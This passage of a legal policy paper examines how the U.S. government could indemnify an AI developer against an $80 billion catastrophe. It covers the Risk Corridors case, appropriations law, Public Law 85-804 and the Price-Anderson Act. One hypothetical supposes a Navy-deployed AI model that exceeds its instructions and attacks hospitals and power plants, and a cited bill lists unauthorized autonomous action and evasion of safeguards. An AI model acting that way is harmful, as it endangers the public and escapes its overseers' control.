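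Congress did not limit the payments or require the program to balance, and the losses were much larger than the profits. For 2014, the government owed unprofitable plans $2.87 billion, while profitable plans owed it $362 million, enough to cover about 13 percent of that amount. The shortfall was about $5.5 billion in the second year and $3.95 billion in the third, for a total of more than $12 billion.

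Instead of appropriating the difference, Congress attached a rider at the end of each year to the appropriation for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that ran the program. The rider barred the agency from using "funds made available by this Act" for Risk Corridors payments. Even after the first rider, the agencies still acknowledged that the law required full payment. More than a hundred insurers pursued the money, according to *Holding Congress to Its Word*, an article on the case. The Federal Circuit accepted that Congress had originally created a debt for the full amount, but held that the riders had repealed or suspended it.

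The government's lawyers argued more broadly to the Supreme Court that the Appropriations Clause and the Anti-Deficiency Act made the duty to pay conditional on appropriations from the beginning, so the government owed only what it had collected from profitable plans. The Court rejected this argument eight to one. Justice Sotomayor explained that both provisions restrict officials who spend money or commit the government to spend it, but do not prevent Congress from creating a debt by statute. The Anti-Deficiency Act also exempts obligations that another law authorizes, and the Risk Corridors statute was such a law.

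The uncapped promise in *Maine Community* was therefore valid because Congress had made it, although no official could have. The Court relied on an 1886 decision that the government owed an official his full statutory salary of $7,500 even though Congress had later appropriated less. The Court also pointed out that other parts of the Affordable Care Act made payments "subject to the availability of appropriations" or set dollar limits. The Risk Corridors section did neither, so the Court declined to read a limit into it.

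The riders failed for a similar reason. They blocked money from one source, and the Supreme Court required much clearer language to cancel the debt. Congress had used broader language elsewhere in the same appropriations laws, blocking the use of money from "this or any other Act." In earlier cases, the Court had accepted that Congress canceled a raise by providing that it "shall not take effect," or reduced a payment by appropriating a smaller sum "in full compensation." The Federal Circuit has also allowed Congress to override a payment formula by expressly setting aside a smaller amount for the coming year.

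Congress could therefore end an indemnity under a bare "shall pay" statute before the developer needs it by expressly repealing the statute. Repealing it after the loss is harder. The Court said that reading the riders as a repeal would raise "serious questions" about whether they had retroactively impaired the insurers' rights, though it did not have to answer them.

A signed contract gives the developer better protection. During the Depression, Congress repealed the laws behind life insurance policies that the government had sold to servicemen during World War I. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that the policies were contracts and that Congress could not take away the holders' rights merely to reduce spending.

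### How the Judgment Fund pays

The insurers also needed a right to sue, because the United States cannot be sued for money without its consent. The Tucker Act gives that consent for many claims in the Court of Federal Claims, but it does not itself create a right to payment. A claimant who relies on a statute must show that the statute "can fairly be interpreted as mandating compensation" by the government. The Supreme Court found that the Risk Corridors statute met this test because it used "shall pay" and compensated insurers for losses they had already suffered. Congress had also provided no separate way to enforce the promise. The Court called the statute one of the "rare laws" that permit such a suit.

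Justice Alito, dissenting alone, objected that the Court was inferring a right to damages that Congress had not expressly created, which it usually refuses to do. He wanted the parties to argue the question more fully. His concern is reasonable in a $12 billion case, but the majority's answer is better. Congress passed the Tucker Act to provide a remedy when the government fails to pay what it owes, and a mandatory duty to pay would mean little without that remedy. A developer with an authorized written indemnity would not face this dispute, since the Tucker Act expressly covers contracts.

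After a claimant wins, the Judgment Fund pays, as long as "payment is not otherwise provided for." The insurers could therefore collect from an appropriation passed decades earlier, even though Congress had refused to provide the money in each year's spending bill. In practice, the Judgment Fund backs both contract authority and an enforceable "shall pay" statute, provided the claimant sues within six years.

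The words "not otherwise provided for" could keep the Judgment Fund from paying when an indemnity has its own fund. GAO has long maintained that a judgment is otherwise provided for if another source is legally available to pay it, even if that source is short of money. If Congress created a $5 billion fund to pay all AI indemnity judgments, the government could argue that the law had already provided for payment and that the developer had to ask Congress for the other $75 billion. Congress could avoid the problem by making clear that the Judgment Fund covers whatever the program's own fund cannot.

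Even a successful claimant may wait years to be paid. The first Risk Corridors losses came in 2014, but the Supreme Court did not rule until April 2020. Land of Lincoln, one of the four insurers in the case, had been in liquidation since 2016. The *Joint Status Report* (2020) in a related lawsuit shows that two weeks after the ruling, insurers asked the Court of Federal Claims to enter judgment "without further delay." An AI developer that owed $80 billion might go bankrupt during a similar wait unless someone lent it money.

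### "Subject to the availability of appropriations"

The government often protects itself by making a payment "subject to the availability of appropriations." The Supreme Court has given this phrase a much narrower effect in contracts than its wording suggests, so the government may still owe the payment after an agency runs out of money.

Under the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act, tribes can sign contracts to run health, education and police services that the federal government would otherwise provide. Congress required the government to pay the full cost of administering these contracts, subject to the availability of appropriations. In *Cherokee Nation of Oklahoma v. Leavitt* (2005), two tribes claimed $3.4 million and $3.5 million in unpaid costs from the Indian Health Service. The agency had received between $1.277 billion and $1.419 billion a year but said it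 needed the money for other priorities. The Supreme Court ruled for the tribes because Congress had appropriated enough unrestricted money to pay these contracts. The money was therefore "available" even though the agency had chosen to spend it on something else.

The Supreme Court's *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012) extended this rule to a harder case, in which Congress had capped the money for administrative costs. For fiscal year 2000, for instance, the Bureau of Indian Affairs could spend "not to exceed $120,229,000" on them, which was enough to pay any one tribe but not all of them. Between 1994 and 2001, appropriations covered only 77 to 92 percent of the total owed to the tribes, and the Interior Department reduced every tribe's payment by the same proportion.

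The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government owed each tribe the full amount. The decision rested on an 1892 case in which a contractor named Ferris had agreed to dredge part of the Delaware River for $37,000. Congress had appropriated $45,000 for the river, but the Army Corps of Engineers spent $17,000 of it on other improvements and ran out of money before he finished. Ferris could still recover the balance. A contractor can find out how much Congress has appropriated for a purpose, but cannot reasonably keep track of everything else the agency does with the money.

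The government again raised the Anti-Deficiency Act, and the Supreme Court answered that the Act restricts officials and does not affect the rights of citizens who contract with the government. That answer does not make the developer's original letter enforceable, because the tribes had contracts that a statute required the government to sign, and each contract was within the amount Congress had provided.

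Chief Justice Roberts (2012), dissenting in *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter*, objected that the government had to pay the full amount even if no appropriated money was left, despite the express condition in the statute. His reading of "availability" is closer to ordinary usage, and the majority's rule allowed total payments to exceed a cap Congress deliberately set. But the majority's rule is fairer to a contractor who has already done the work and could not have known the agency was promising too much to others.

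The *Ramah* rule protects a contractor with a modest indemnity claim, but not one with a catastrophic claim. Suppose that the AI developer's authorized contract is subject to the availability of appropriations and that Congress has given the agency $500 million for such contracts. Under *Ramah*, a $50 million claim is safe even if the agency has already spent the whole amount on other contractors. An $80 billion claim is not, because Congress never appropriated enough to pay it. The Court in *Ramah* distinguished the tribes from a dredging contractor it had turned away in 1921, who could not recover more than the specific appropriation from which he alone was to be paid.

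*Ramah* might also help a contractor whose indemnity contains GAO's 1975 clause, which limits payment to appropriations available when the loss occurs. In the earlier example, a contractor with a $300 million loss in September received only the $8 million that remained. It could now argue that the full $500 million was "available" because Congress had appropriated it. That argument is probably weak, because the clause refers specifically to the time of the loss and is meant to protect the agency from owing money it has already committed. An agency that wants to pay only from its remaining balance would still be wise to write "remaining balance" into the clause.

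The Federal Circuit had interpreted the phrase more favorably to the government. In 1999 it held that a tribal police department on the Oglala Sioux reservation could not recover administrative costs beyond a cap like the one in *Ramah*. It reached the same result in 2010 in a case brought by the Arctic Slope Native Association, an Alaskan tribal health organization. The Supreme Court rejected that approach for contracts in *Ramah*.

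For some payments that come directly from a statute, the government still owes only what Congress appropriates. The federal government pays counties each year to make up for the property tax they cannot collect on federal land. The statute provided that the Interior Secretary "shall make a payment," but another section made the money "available only as provided in appropriation laws." When Congress appropriated too little, Greenlee County, Arizona, sued for the rest, and in 2007 the Federal Circuit held that the government did not owe it. Prairie County, Montana, tried again after *Ramah* and lost in 2015, because the court concluded that the *Ramah* rule protects people who have contracts with the government, and the counties had none. Victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the counties' position if Congress promised them compensation directly, with the same limiting words and no contract.

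## Indemnity for defense contractors under Public Law 85-804

If the AI developer's customer were the Navy, Congress might not need to pass a new law to authorize the indemnity. Public Law 85-804, enacted in 1958, lets the President exempt defense agencies from ordinary contracting law, and agencies have used it to give contractors indemnities with no dollar limit. This law comes closer than any other existing federal power to making the agency head's letter lawful. But it covers only hazards that the contract identifies, and Congress appropriated no money for it.

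### How the President lifted the limit

The statute descends from the First War Powers Act of 1941, which the oil companies relied on in *Shell*. President Roosevelt implemented that act through Executive Order 9001 in December 1941, and President Truman issued a successor order in February 1951, during the Korean War. The 1958 statute keeps the same basic power. Under the U.S. Code's *National Defense Contracts* chapter, the President may let any agency with national defense functions make or amend contracts "without regard to other provisions of law" on contracting if he thinks this would "facilitate the national defense."

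The section of Public Law 85-804 that grants this power does not mention indemnity. President Eisenhower implemented it through Executive Order 10789 in November 1958, but paragraph 1 let the Defense Department contract only "within the limits of the amounts appropriated" and any contract authority Congress had provided. Roosevelt's order had contained a similar limit, and the one in Eisenhower's order remained for thirteen years.

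President Nixon lifted the limit to appropriated amounts for certain indemnities in July 1971 by adding paragraph 1A. The limit now "shall not apply to contractual provisions" that indemnify a contractor against certain losses from risks "that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear in nature." An official who signs such a provision therefore doesn't violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, even if the promise has no maximum. The change came too late for the makers of Agent Orange, who had filled their orders in the 1960s.

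Only Congress can authorize an open-ended indemnity, but an executive order can provide for one here because Congress gave the President the power to set aside contracting laws. Both sides in *Shell* accepted that the 1941 version of that power reached the Anti-Deficiency Act, and the Supreme Court in *Hercules* also counted the defense indemnity among those that Congress had allowed. The weakness of relying on an executive order is that a President can narrow or withdraw paragraph 1A for future contracts without asking Congress.

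### National emergency and national defense

According to the U.S. Code, agencies can use the power only while a national emergency is in force, whether Congress or the President declared it, and for the six months after it ends. This condition has had little practical effect. In 1973, *Senate Report 93-549* found that the emergencies Roosevelt declared in 1933 and Truman declared in December 1950 were still in force. Congress later limited such emergencies in the National Emergencies Act but exempted Public Law 85-804 from those limits. Truman's proclamation therefore still seems to satisfy the condition, and later presidents have declared many more emergencies.

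The requirement to facilitate the national defense is almost as flexible. From April to September 2020, President Trump let the Department of Veterans Affairs use the statute for contracts to fight COVID-19, on the basis that its response to the virus was a national defense function. The order permanently covers the Defense Department and twelve other agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, NASA and the former Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions now belong largely to the Energy Department. The Energy Department has used the power at a research site, Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose contract includes the clause *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (2020).

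An agency buying AI services would probably have no trouble with either condition. Most of the difficulty lies in the application.

### How a contractor gets the indemnity

Suppose the developer wants the indemnity for a model it will supply to the Navy. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules, sets out the procedure under *Extraordinary Contractual Actions*. The developer first applies to the contracting officer. It must define the hazard and explain how the work would expose the company to it. An executive with authority to bind the company must list all applicable insurance, with the insurers' names, dollar limits, deductibles and any exclusions. The developer must also state what further insurance it could buy, at what cost, and whether another government program already indemnifies it against similar risks.

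The contracting officer reviews the application with lawyers and program staff, and can reject it without sending it any higher. To recommend approval, the officer must agree with the company on how to define the hazard. The officer must also state in the file that the indemnity would facilitate the national defense, that the hazard could cost the company more than the financial protection reasonably available to it, and that the company is complying with the government's safety requirements. The government has detailed rules on handling explosives that apply to a rocket motor, but the officer might find few binding requirements to check for an AI model.

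Only the head of the agency, in this case the Secretary of the Navy, can approve the developer's request, whatever the amount. The Secretary may require the developer to carry a certain amount of insurance, after considering what private insurers offer and charge. If the Secretary approves the request in writing, the contracting officer puts the indemnity clause and the agreed definition into the contract. The executive order makes the approval "final," which should make it harder for a later administration to argue that the risk never deserved an indemnity.

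Congress may not be notified of the indemnity. The statute forbids commitments above $150 million until the armed services committees have received written notice and 60 days of continuous session have passed. Congress raised that threshold from $25 million in 2022. The FAR exempts these indemnities from the notice requirement, but the statute contains no such exemption. The officials who wrote the FAR may have thought that an indemnity with no stated amount does not commit the government to any particular sum. That reading is hard to reconcile with GAO's view that an unlimited indemnity is a commitment from the day an official signs it. The developer would be wise to ask the Navy to notify the committees anyway, since the government might otherwise use the missing notice as a defense against an $80 billion claim.

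### What the clause covers

The standard clause, FAR's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), covers third-party claims for death, personal injury, and damage to property or loss of its use. It also covers damage to the contractor's own property and to government property, but not lost profits on either. The loss must result from the hazard defined in the contract, and the government pays only what insurance or another source does not. The contractor pays its insurance deductibles. If it later reduces the coverage it had when the agency approved the indemnity, the government does not cover the difference.

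In cost-reimbursement contracts, the indemnity applies regardless of the clause that limits the government's total payments. In 1982, GAO objected to the same feature in the standard liability clause, when no statute authorized it.

The exclusion for misconduct is narrow. If a senior manager causes the catastrophe through willful misconduct or bad faith, the company loses its protection against the government's claims and for damage to company property, but it is still protected against victims' claims. So if the developer's chief executive knew that the model was dangerous and released it to the Navy anyway, the United States would still cover what the developer owed the public. This makes some sense as a way to get victims paid, but it gives the company less reason to be careful.

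The government can pay victims directly instead of paying the company, so victims would not have to rely on a bankrupt company to collect for them. But the clause does not give victims a right to demand direct payment, and it bars any payment until the agency head finds the amount "just and reasonable." A very large claim could lead to a lawsuit over that finding.

Neither the statute nor the clause specifies a source of funds. Defense Department officials told GAO that the department could pay a claim from available funds but would probably ask Congress for a special appropriation for a larger one. For an $80 billion claim, the indemnity would therefore work much like contract authority. If Congress refused to appropriate the money, the contractor could sue and seek payment from the Judgment Fund.

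### GAO's 2024 review

Congress worried that disputes over indemnity were delaying advanced weapons and asked GAO to investigate. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2024) covered seven parts of the Defense Department over fiscal years 2008 to 2022. GAO counted requests under Public Law 85-804 and under a narrower law for research contracts.

Four of the seven had received indemnity requests, about 348 in total: 281 at the Navy, 30 at the Defense Logistics Agency, 25 at the Air Force and 12 at the Missile Defense Agency. By September 2023 they had approved 328 and were still considering four more. The Navy could not establish what had happened to the other 16. GAO recorded no confirmed denials, and none of the four organizations had paid an indemnity claim.

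The counts are estimates. The Air Force could supply data only from 2014 on, and only the Navy could report its classified requests, which numbered 42. The department does not track these indemnities centrally, so nobody knows how much it might owe. In 1998 Congress repealed the requirement for an annual report. The executive order still requires one, but department officials told GAO that they no longer compile it.

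The high approval rate is little help in predicting whether the developer would get indemnity for a new kind of hazard. The Navy renews its approvals for nuclear programs every year, and many of the other requests involved familiar work such as rocket launches. A contractor may also withdraw an unusual request before a formal decision. The Army, for example, reported one request that the contractor withdrew.

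The lack of payments is similarly weak evidence that these promises cost little. They cover rare disasters, so fifteen years without one is unsurprising. Claims can also arrive decades after the contract, as DuPont's and Shell's did.

The Missile Defense Agency estimated that a request takes three to six months, and the Air Force estimated eight months to a year, though disagreements can make the process longer. In 2021 and 2022, contractors asked the Navy to cover missiles carried on Virginia-class submarines and a hypersonic missile called Conventional Prompt Strike. Navy officials thought the standard clauses let companies escape responsibility for misconduct, and negotiations lasted into early 2023. During the negotiations, contractors on the submarine program declined to order parts that take a long time to make.

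The Navy persuaded three of the four companies to accept stricter terms. One version removes the indemnity altogether, including for victims' claims, if the officials who oversee and sign off on the work commit willful misconduct or fraud. The fourth company agreed that if misconduct at that level caused a loss its insurance did not fully cover, it would pay the first $1 million, the Navy would pay the rest up to $1 billion, and the company would pay everything above that. On those terms, the AI developer would bear about $79 billion of an $80 billion loss caused by a dishonest engineering manager. Air Force lawyers opposed stricter terms like these because a company left with a catastrophic loss might no longer be able to supply the military.

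GAO also interviewed insurers, whose caution helps explain why contractors want the indemnity. About 25 companies provide most of the aviation insurance for defense contractors, which covers missiles and satellites as well as aircraft. They generally will not insure unusually hazardous work, and they don't expect to cover classified work because they cannot examine it. They also worry that one event could lead to several claims. All six main contractors on NASA's Space Launch System and Orion spacecraft used the same insurers, who at first wanted to withdraw. NASA, the contractors and the insurers solved this with a single shared policy, and NASA indemnified losses above the policy's limit. Insurers could face the same problem with AI if many contractors built their products on one model.

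The review's only recommendation was that the department encourage contracting officers to consider using its own team of insurance specialists when they assess requests, and the department agreed. The Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency had found the team useful, but the Navy had not used it, and some officials at the Defense Logistics Agency did not know it existed.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

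The government's rewrite of the FAR has not changed these rules much. On August 1, 2025, *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025) announced replacement text that agencies could adopt before the formal rulemaking. The new text keeps the application requirements, the decision by the agency head and the exemption from notifying Congress.

The new text drops a warning that agencies may not use the statute "in a manner that encourages carelessness and laxity." It also mentions only sound judgment, where the old text told officials to act with "care, restraint, and exercise of sound judgment." The FAR edition effective in March 2026 still contained the old wording. Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, with proposals for 20 parts of the regulation, according to the legal guide *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*.

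The deleted warning had little legal force, but it was the clearest acknowledgment in these rules that an indemnified company may take less care. An agency considering an AI indemnity would have good reason to keep the warning in mind.

### The indemnity for research contracts

The military has a separate power to indemnify companies doing research and development. It was 10 U.S.C. 2354 for decades and is now 10 U.S.C. 3861. It also covers risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous," but the U.S. Code (2020) limits it to losses that "arise out of the direct performance of the contract." This table compares the two powers, and its row on misconduct uses the standard contract clauses.

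| | Public Law 85-804 | 10 U.S.C. 3861 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Any that facilitate the national defense | Military research and development |
| National emergency | Required | Not required |
| Who approves | The agency head | The military secretary, who may delegate |
| Willful misconduct by senior managers | Victims' claims remain covered | No claims remain covered |
| Source of money | None specified | The contract's own funds, unobligated research and development funds, or a specific appropriation |
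| Requests in GAO's review | 314 | 34 |

The research indemnity lets the military pay a modest claim without waiting for Congress. To pay a large one, it would have to take money from other research. No research budget has $80 billion to spare, so the developer would still depend on a new appropriation.

The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR lets an agency use both powers in a contract that combines research with other work, but Public Law 85-804 then applies only to work that the research indemnity does not cover (DFARS's *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work*). If the Navy paid the developer to train a new model and then run it on Navy networks, a lawyer would have to decide which stage caused any harm. That could be difficult if a flaw from training went unnoticed until the model was in use.

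### A model supplied to the Navy

Suppose the Navy uses the developer's model to defend its computer networks. The model goes beyond its instructions, attacks systems outside the Navy and shuts down hospitals and power plants. People die, equipment burns out and thousands of businesses close for weeks.

The contract would have to define a runaway cyber operation as unusually hazardous, and the hazards that the military usually indemnifies are physical. Congress defined unusually hazardous risks in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. The definition covers burning, explosion, detonation, impact and the release of toxic or hazardous materials in certain programs, such as hypersonic weapons, but does not list runaway cyber operations. It applies only to a report that Congress asked for, but the Navy told GAO that it now considers the definition when judging indemnity requests.

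Contractors told GAO they were unsure whether the department would indemnify cybersecurity risks and emerging technologies. Department officials replied that they preferred no fixed definition because it might exclude risks that deserved coverage. Their argument is stronger, at least for AI, because any definition written before 2022 would probably have left it out. But without a definition, a developer must persuade one Secretary to get indemnity.

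The parties would have to draft the wording themselves. A U.S. Senate bill offers some language, listing model behavior that would concern the Defense Department, including "unauthorized autonomous action," evasion of safeguards, and new capabilities related to cyberattacks or to chemical or biological weapons. The definition would also have to cover later versions of the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Defense Department needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade. The version that causes the harm may therefore differ greatly from the one the Secretary approved.

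Even with a good definition, the indemnity might not cover the whole $80 billion. It would cover the deaths and the burned-out equipment. A business that lost income because its computers stopped working could argue that it had lost the use of its property, but the argument would be much weaker for a business that lost income only because its customers stayed at home. If the developer were liable for that second kind of loss, it might have to pay for it itself.

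The developer might also need a separate finding from the Secretary of Defense. Since 2003, agencies have faced extra restrictions on indemnifying anything that the Department of Homeland Security could designate as an anti-terrorism technology, a category that includes information technology and software services. Sellers of such technology can get protection under another law, the SAFETY Act. If the Navy's model could qualify for designation, the Secretary would have to find that the indemnity was necessary for timely and effective military or intelligence activities. A civilian agency would need advice from Homeland Security and approval from the director of OMB.

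The Navy could still cover the model. If the Secretary were willing and the lawyers defined the hazard carefully, the indemnity would probably be valid for deaths, injuries and property damage. There is no public record of an AI developer requesting such an indemnity or of an agency granting one, but agencies do not routinely publish these requests and some are classified.

### The same model sold to the public

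Now suppose the Navy's copy works perfectly, but the developer also sells the model to the public. A customer's copy attacks the same hospitals and power plants, and the developer owes the same $80 billion.

The Navy's indemnity would not cover this loss. Public Law 85-804 authorizes agencies to make and change government contracts, but the customer's agreement is with the developer. The indemnity covers only losses from a hazard that the government contract defines. To recommend approval, the contracting officer had to state that the Navy's contract would involve that hazard, but the public copy would have done the same damage even if the Navy had never bought anything.

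An administration might try to get around this by having an agency buy a single subscription and define the hazard as harm from any copy of the model, wherever it ran. The executive order does not expressly rule this out, because it lacks the research indemnity's requirement that losses arise from direct performance of the contract. The Secretary could argue that the country's defense depends on keeping the developer in business. Courts would be reluctant to second-guess that judgment, and the Federal Circuit read wartime powers broadly in *Shell*.

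It would still be a poor basis for an $80 billion claim. The indemnity would have almost nothing to do with the purchase, and a later administration could argue that the agency had used a contracting power to create a national insurance program for one company. The developer would not learn whether a court accepted that argument until after the catastrophe.

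## Nuclear accident indemnity under the Price-Anderson Act

The Navy's indemnity could not protect the AI developer's sales to the public, because Public Law 85-804 works only through government contracts. Congress faced the same problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors and sell electricity to ordinary customers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 attached an indemnity to the license to run a reactor, so a company did not need a government contract to be covered. The Act also authorized a separate indemnity for contractors doing nuclear work for the government.

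The main provisions, in section 2210 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, provide compensation for accident victims but also limit what victims can recover. One subsection waives the Anti-Deficiency Act, citing it by section number.

### How the federal layer for large reactors disappeared

The government had a near-monopoly on atomic energy until 1954, when Congress opened the field to private companies. A serious accident seemed unlikely, but its possible cost deterred them from investing. Judge Taranto's opinion in *Cotter Corp., N.S.L. v. United States* (2025) quotes a 1957 Senate report that called liability "a major roadblock" to industry's participation.

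Congress responded by dividing the cost into layers. Subsections (a) and (b) require a reactor owner to have a set amount of "financial protection," usually private insurance, as a condition of its license. Subsection (c) requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, to agree to indemnify the owner for liability above that amount, up to $500 million per accident. Private companies then offered $60 million of insurance, which brought the amount available to $560 million.

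The current text of subsection (c), in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, reduces the $500 million federal indemnity by every dollar of required financial protection above $60 million. This formula became important after 1975, when Congress made all large reactors share any accident costs above the damaged plant's own insurance. The regulator could set the maximum share at between $2 million and $5 million per reactor, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*. At $5 million each, ten new reactors would cut the federal indemnity by $50 million. By 1982 the indemnity had practically vanished for large reactors without another vote in Congress.

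The industry's shares are now much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the figures as of February 2025. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. For damages above that amount, the owners of 95 reactors would pay up to $158.0 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. A 5 percent surcharge could raise the amount available for one accident to about $16.3 billion. The largest payments so far, about $71 million after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, did not exhaust the private insurance.

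Victims might wait years for the full amount, because the law limits each owner's payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year. The industry could pay about $2.3 billion a year, so it would need seven annual payments to provide its $15.0 billion. If victims' claims come due faster than that, subsection (b)(4) requires the NRC to ask Congress for an advance, or to borrow from the Treasury as far as an appropriations act allows. The owners would repay the money with interest through their later payments. The NRC can also guarantee the share of an owner that cannot pay on time, and take a lien on the plant, but it would have to fund that guarantee in the same two ways, both of which require Congress to act first.

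The NRC still indemnifies reactors below 100 megawatts, but requires them to carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on their capacity and the nearby population. If a small plant carries $74 million, the formula in subsection (c) provides $486 million of federal indemnity, for a total of $560 million. University reactors run by nonprofit institutions need no insurance, and the NRC indemnifies them for liability above $250,000, up to $500 million.

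The company NuScale proposed plants with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Although the six could together generate 462 megawatts, a single policy of up to $74 million would cover them all, and the total available for an accident would be less than 4 percent of the amount for one large reactor. Congress indexed the large reactors' shares to inflation but left the $500 million in subsection (c) at its 1957 figure. The Congressional Research Service reported that the NRC was studying higher coverage for these plants.

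In March 2024 Congress extended the authority to cover new reactors and contractors by forty years, to December 31, 2065. Reactors that already have coverage keep it for as long as they operate. Existing reactors therefore stayed covered when Congress let the authority for new reactors lapse from the end of 2003 until August 2005.

### The indemnity for Energy Department contractors

Congress greatly increased the federal promise to indemnify contractors a few years after its promise to indemnify large reactors had nearly disappeared. Subsection (d) covers companies that run nuclear weapons plants, laboratories and cleanup projects for the Energy Department. The limit was $500 million until 1988, when Congress raised it to about $9.4 billion. Congress set it at $10 billion in 2005, with an inflation adjustment every five years, and the 2023 adjustment raised it to $16.6 billion. In 2024,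 Congress raised the limit for accidents outside the United States from $500 million to $2 billion.

Before 1988 the Department of Energy could choose whether to give a contractor this indemnity. Now it must do so for every contract that involves a risk of nuclear liability, unless the NRC's system already applies. According to the department's report to Congress, *Price-Anderson Act* (2023), the indemnity applies even if the contract omits the clause. A contractor therefore does not have to persuade an agency head that its particular hazard deserves protection, as it would under Public Law 85-804. Price-Anderson has also replaced that law for nuclear accidents under these contracts and is now the only source of indemnity for them.

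The indemnity protects anyone who may be legally liable for the accident, including people with no connection to the contractor. When Congress considered the bill in 1957, one example was an airline that would be covered if it neglected an engine and its plane crashed into a reactor as a result. The indemnity applies even if the person caused the accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct. Victims therefore do not have to work out which of several companies was at fault before they can find one with money. The Energy Secretary can also take over the defense of a claim and settle it.

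State law generally decides who is liable and for what. The indemnity excludes workers' compensation claims, acts of war and damage to property used in the activity at the accident site. In 2023 the Department of Energy told Congress that the war exclusion did not cover sabotage or terrorism. But in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the Department of Justice cited a 1983 Energy Department report to argue that the indemnity might not cover harm from such acts, because the harm might have too little connection with the contract. The two positions are technically compatible, but a contractor would have good reason to want the point settled in the statute, as would an AI developer worried about terrorists stealing its model.

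### The words that set aside the Anti-Deficiency Act

The cap on the contractor indemnity would not by itself make the indemnity lawful. Without special authority, the Energy Department would need $16.6 billion available before it could sign even one agreement. Subsection (j) provides that authority by allowing the NRC or the Energy Secretary to "make contracts in advance of appropriations and incur obligations without regard to" a list of provisions in title 31 of the U.S. Code.

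The first part of that phrase grants contract authority. The second part removes the remaining obstacles:

- Section 1341 contains the two main prohibitions of the Anti-Deficiency Act. Because subsection (j) waives the whole section, officials may promise more than an existing appropriation contains, as well as promising before there is one.
- Sections 1349, 1350 and 1351 cover discipline, criminal penalties and the duty to report violations. An official who signs an indemnity therefore has nothing to report and no penalty to fear.
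- Subchapter II of chapter 15 governs apportionment, the process by which OMB releases an agency's money in stages during the year.

The list also includes section 1342, which restricts the acceptance of voluntary services and has little to do with indemnities. It omits the Adequacy of Appropriations Act, the companion statute on contracts, but this should do no harm because that Act permits any contract authorized by law.

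Subsection (j) is much better drafted than the wartime powers in *Shell*, which the courts had to trace through a chain of delegation. It identifies both the officials and the provisions they may disregard. However, it cites those provisions by number, and Congress may later renumber them. Until Congress substituted the modern list in 1988, subsection (j) still cited the Anti-Deficiency Act as "section 3679 of the Revised Statutes," although the current numbering dates from 1982.

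Subsection (j) has no dollar limit. Congress put the limits in subsections (c), (d) and (e). If another statute authorized the agency head to indemnify AI developers and repeated the wording of (j), the original letter would not violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, even though it sets no maximum.

The subsection provides no money, however. The Department of Energy describes its indemnity payments as "not subject to the availability of funds," but while the department would owe the debt regardless of available funds, it would need funds to pay it. As with other contract authority, the department would have to ask Congress for the money after a large accident, and an unpaid contractor would have to sue.

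Price-Anderson makes one small exception for emergencies. Subsection (m) lets the NRC and the Energy Department give victims immediate help from any money Congress has appropriated to them. They can pay before anyone has established who was liable, and without asking victims to give up their claims. This money would cover little of the $16.6 billion, but people who have to leave their homes would not need to wait for a new appropriation.

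### Losses above the limit

Subsection (e) limits the total liability of everyone the indemnity protects. Once claims from an accident reach the limit, they owe nothing more. For an accident at a large reactor, the limit equals the insurance and industry payments, including the surcharge. For an Energy Department contractor, it equals the federal indemnity plus any insurance the department required. The government has therefore promised to cover everything an uninsured contractor could owe.

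Suppose an accident at one large reactor caused $80 billion in damage. Victims would share about $16.3 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar of their losses, and the other $63.7 billion would have no source of payment. If the AI developer had the same protection, it might survive its catastrophe without any federal money, because the law would have canceled most of what it owed and left the victims to bear the loss.

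A loss on this scale is realistic. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the three-reactor Fukushima disaster of 2011 has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of industry payments.

If damage exceeds the limit, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it decides is necessary for full and prompt compensation. Under the procedure in subsection (i), the NRC or the Energy Department surveys and reports on the damage. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess and at least one plan for full compensation, including possible sources of money. Those sources could include a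 tax on the industry, since subsection (e) expressly preserves Congress's power to tax reactor owners for this purpose. Special rules then limit committee delay and floor debate in the Senate.

Meanwhile, the federal court supervises the available money. Without its approval, payments cannot exceed 15 percent of the limit, or about $2.4 billion for a large reactor. The court can divide the rest among types of claim and reserve some for illnesses that appear later.

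None of this entitles victims to the other $63.7 billion or gives them a debt to sue on. The Senate's special rules cover only a resolution approving a plan, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and it could refuse. The undertaking still helps victims, because it requires the President to propose a plan and makes it harder for senators to keep the proposal from a vote. But it is much closer to the conditional offers that the State Department considered making to Australia than to an indemnity.

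The same section thus contains four federal promises of very different strength.

| Subsection | What the government promises | Maximum per accident | If Congress votes no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) | To indemnify reactors with less than $560 million of required protection | $500 million, less any reduction under the formula | The owner can sue on its agreement |
| (d) | To indemnify Energy Department contractors | $16.6 billion in the United States | The contractor can sue |
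| (b)(4) | To seek an advance on the industry's payments | No fixed amount | Victims wait for the industry to pay |
| (e)(2) | To review the accident and take necessary action | None stated | Victims have no further claim |

### Cotter's claim under a 1962 agreement

The contractor indemnity has led to a lawsuit over who can rely on a 1962 agreement. From 1942, Mallinckrodt Chemical Works processed uranium in St. Louis for the government's atomic weapons program. In August 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to indemnify Mallinckrodt "and other persons indemnified" for up to $500 million per accident. Under the agreement, this duty would continue after the contract ended.

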